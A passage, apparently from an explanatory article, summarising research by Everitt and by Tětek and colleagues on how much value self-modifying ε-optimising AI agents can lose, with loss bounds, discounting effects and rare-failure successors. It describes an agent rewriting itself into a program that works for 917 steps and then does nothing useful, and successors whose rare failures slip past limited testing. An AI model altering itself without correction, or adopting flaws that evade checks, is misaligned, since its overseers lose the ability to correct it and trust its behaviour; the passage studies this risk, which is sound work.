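from step t onwards. The second term is the most that anyone could lose.

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the most an agent could lose is 100. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.03 at step 101, 1.5 at step 501 and the full 100 by step 918. A single rewrite could cause this entire loss, by installing a program that works perfectly for 917 steps and then does nothing useful. An ε-optimiser that can't modify itself never loses more than ε from any point on, because it chooses afresh at each step and each choice has to be nearly the best. After a rewrite, the new program makes the later choices without having to meet that standard at each step.

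The other three agents always choose what looks best to them, so Everitt and colleagues' argument still rules out any successor that does worse by their own utility function and beliefs. They make the same mistakes after 1,000 rewrites as they did at the start. But these mistakes can already be enormous. The bound for a misaligned agent is 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100 with the same numbers. For an ignorant agent it is

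$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which comes to about 99.5 out of 100. This bound is exact to within a factor of two, so a 1 per cent error in an agent's predictions at each step can cost it about half of everything it could have gained, with or without self-modification.

Tětek and colleagues' result for ε-optimisers describes the worst case, so some of these agents may decline less. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, that no one corrects it, and that its errors have a strict upper limit. Real errors are probably small most of the time and occasionally large. The model also keeps the agent's program separate from the environment.

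The exponential growth depends most on discounting. If the agent weighted every step up to a fixed deadline equally, the same argument would limit the loss from any step onward to at most ε. The loss wouldn't matter to designers who cared as little about step 918 as the agent does, but Tětek and colleagues think it likely that the designers care about the distant future and added the discount factor only to make the calculation manageable.

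Even without discounting, an ε-optimiser may accept a successor that fails completely in rare situations. With the same numbers, it could adopt a program that loses nearly everything after a one-in-10,000 observation, because the expected loss is just under 0.01. About 30,000 random tests would probably reveal that flaw, but 100 almost certainly wouldn't.
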